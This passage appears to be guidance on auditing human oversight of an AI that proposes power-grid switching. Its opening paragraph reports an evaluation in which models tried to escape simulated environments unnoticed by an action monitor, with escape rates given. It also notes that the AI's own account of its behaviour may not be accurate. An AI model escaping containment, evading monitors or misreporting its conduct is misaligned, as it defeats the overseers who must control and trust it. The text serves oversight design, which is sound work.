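AISI also told models to escape from simulated closed environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in under 15% of the runs in which they tried. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions,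 and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems. The experts disagreed on whether monitoring an AI's actions will be enough to prevent harm in future. The storm company can monitor actions more easily than most, because every remote switching command passes through its gateway and crews can check the result on the ground. It should base its audit on the gateway's records and the crews' reports, and treat the AI's explanation of its own behaviour as a lead to follow up.

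### Signs of command in name only

Between audits, the board can look for signs that people have stopped exercising command. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander never revises a limit | Nobody reviews the limits | The season was calm and the limits fitted | Look for events in the log that should have prompted a change |
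| Officers approve every escalation | They have stopped reading the requests | The AI escalates too readily, and its proposals are sound | Plant some errors |
| Nobody has practised a halt | Nobody knows whether it works | The system is new, and the first exercise is next month | Order a halt |
| The commander renews the rules within a minute | The commander signs without reading | Nothing has changed, and the commander has followed events all night | Ask the commander to explain one rule |
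| The AI escalates almost nothing | A threshold is too high or broken | The weather has been quiet | Create cases just past the thresholds |
| No crew leader ever tightens a limit | Crew leaders fear blame for delays | The limits are already strict | Ask them in confidence |

Simple arithmetic can help with the second sign. If 5% of escalated proposals are wrong and officers catch 80% of those errors, they should refuse about four proposals in 100. A run of 100 approvals would then happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But if only 0.5% of proposals are wrong, such a run is quite likely, so the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

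Frequent refusals don't prove that oversight is good, because officers may be refusing sound proposals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining refusal rates, the reasons for refusals and the time spent on reviews, and reading individual cases. If an officer's median review took four seconds when a proper check takes a minute, the auditor should start with that officer's cases.

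The board should decide before the audit what will happen if the company fails. For example, if a halt takes more than ten minutes or officers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors, the board might bar the AI from proposing any switching until the company passes a new test. Managers will find it easy to explain away a bad result once the results are in and the next storm season is close.
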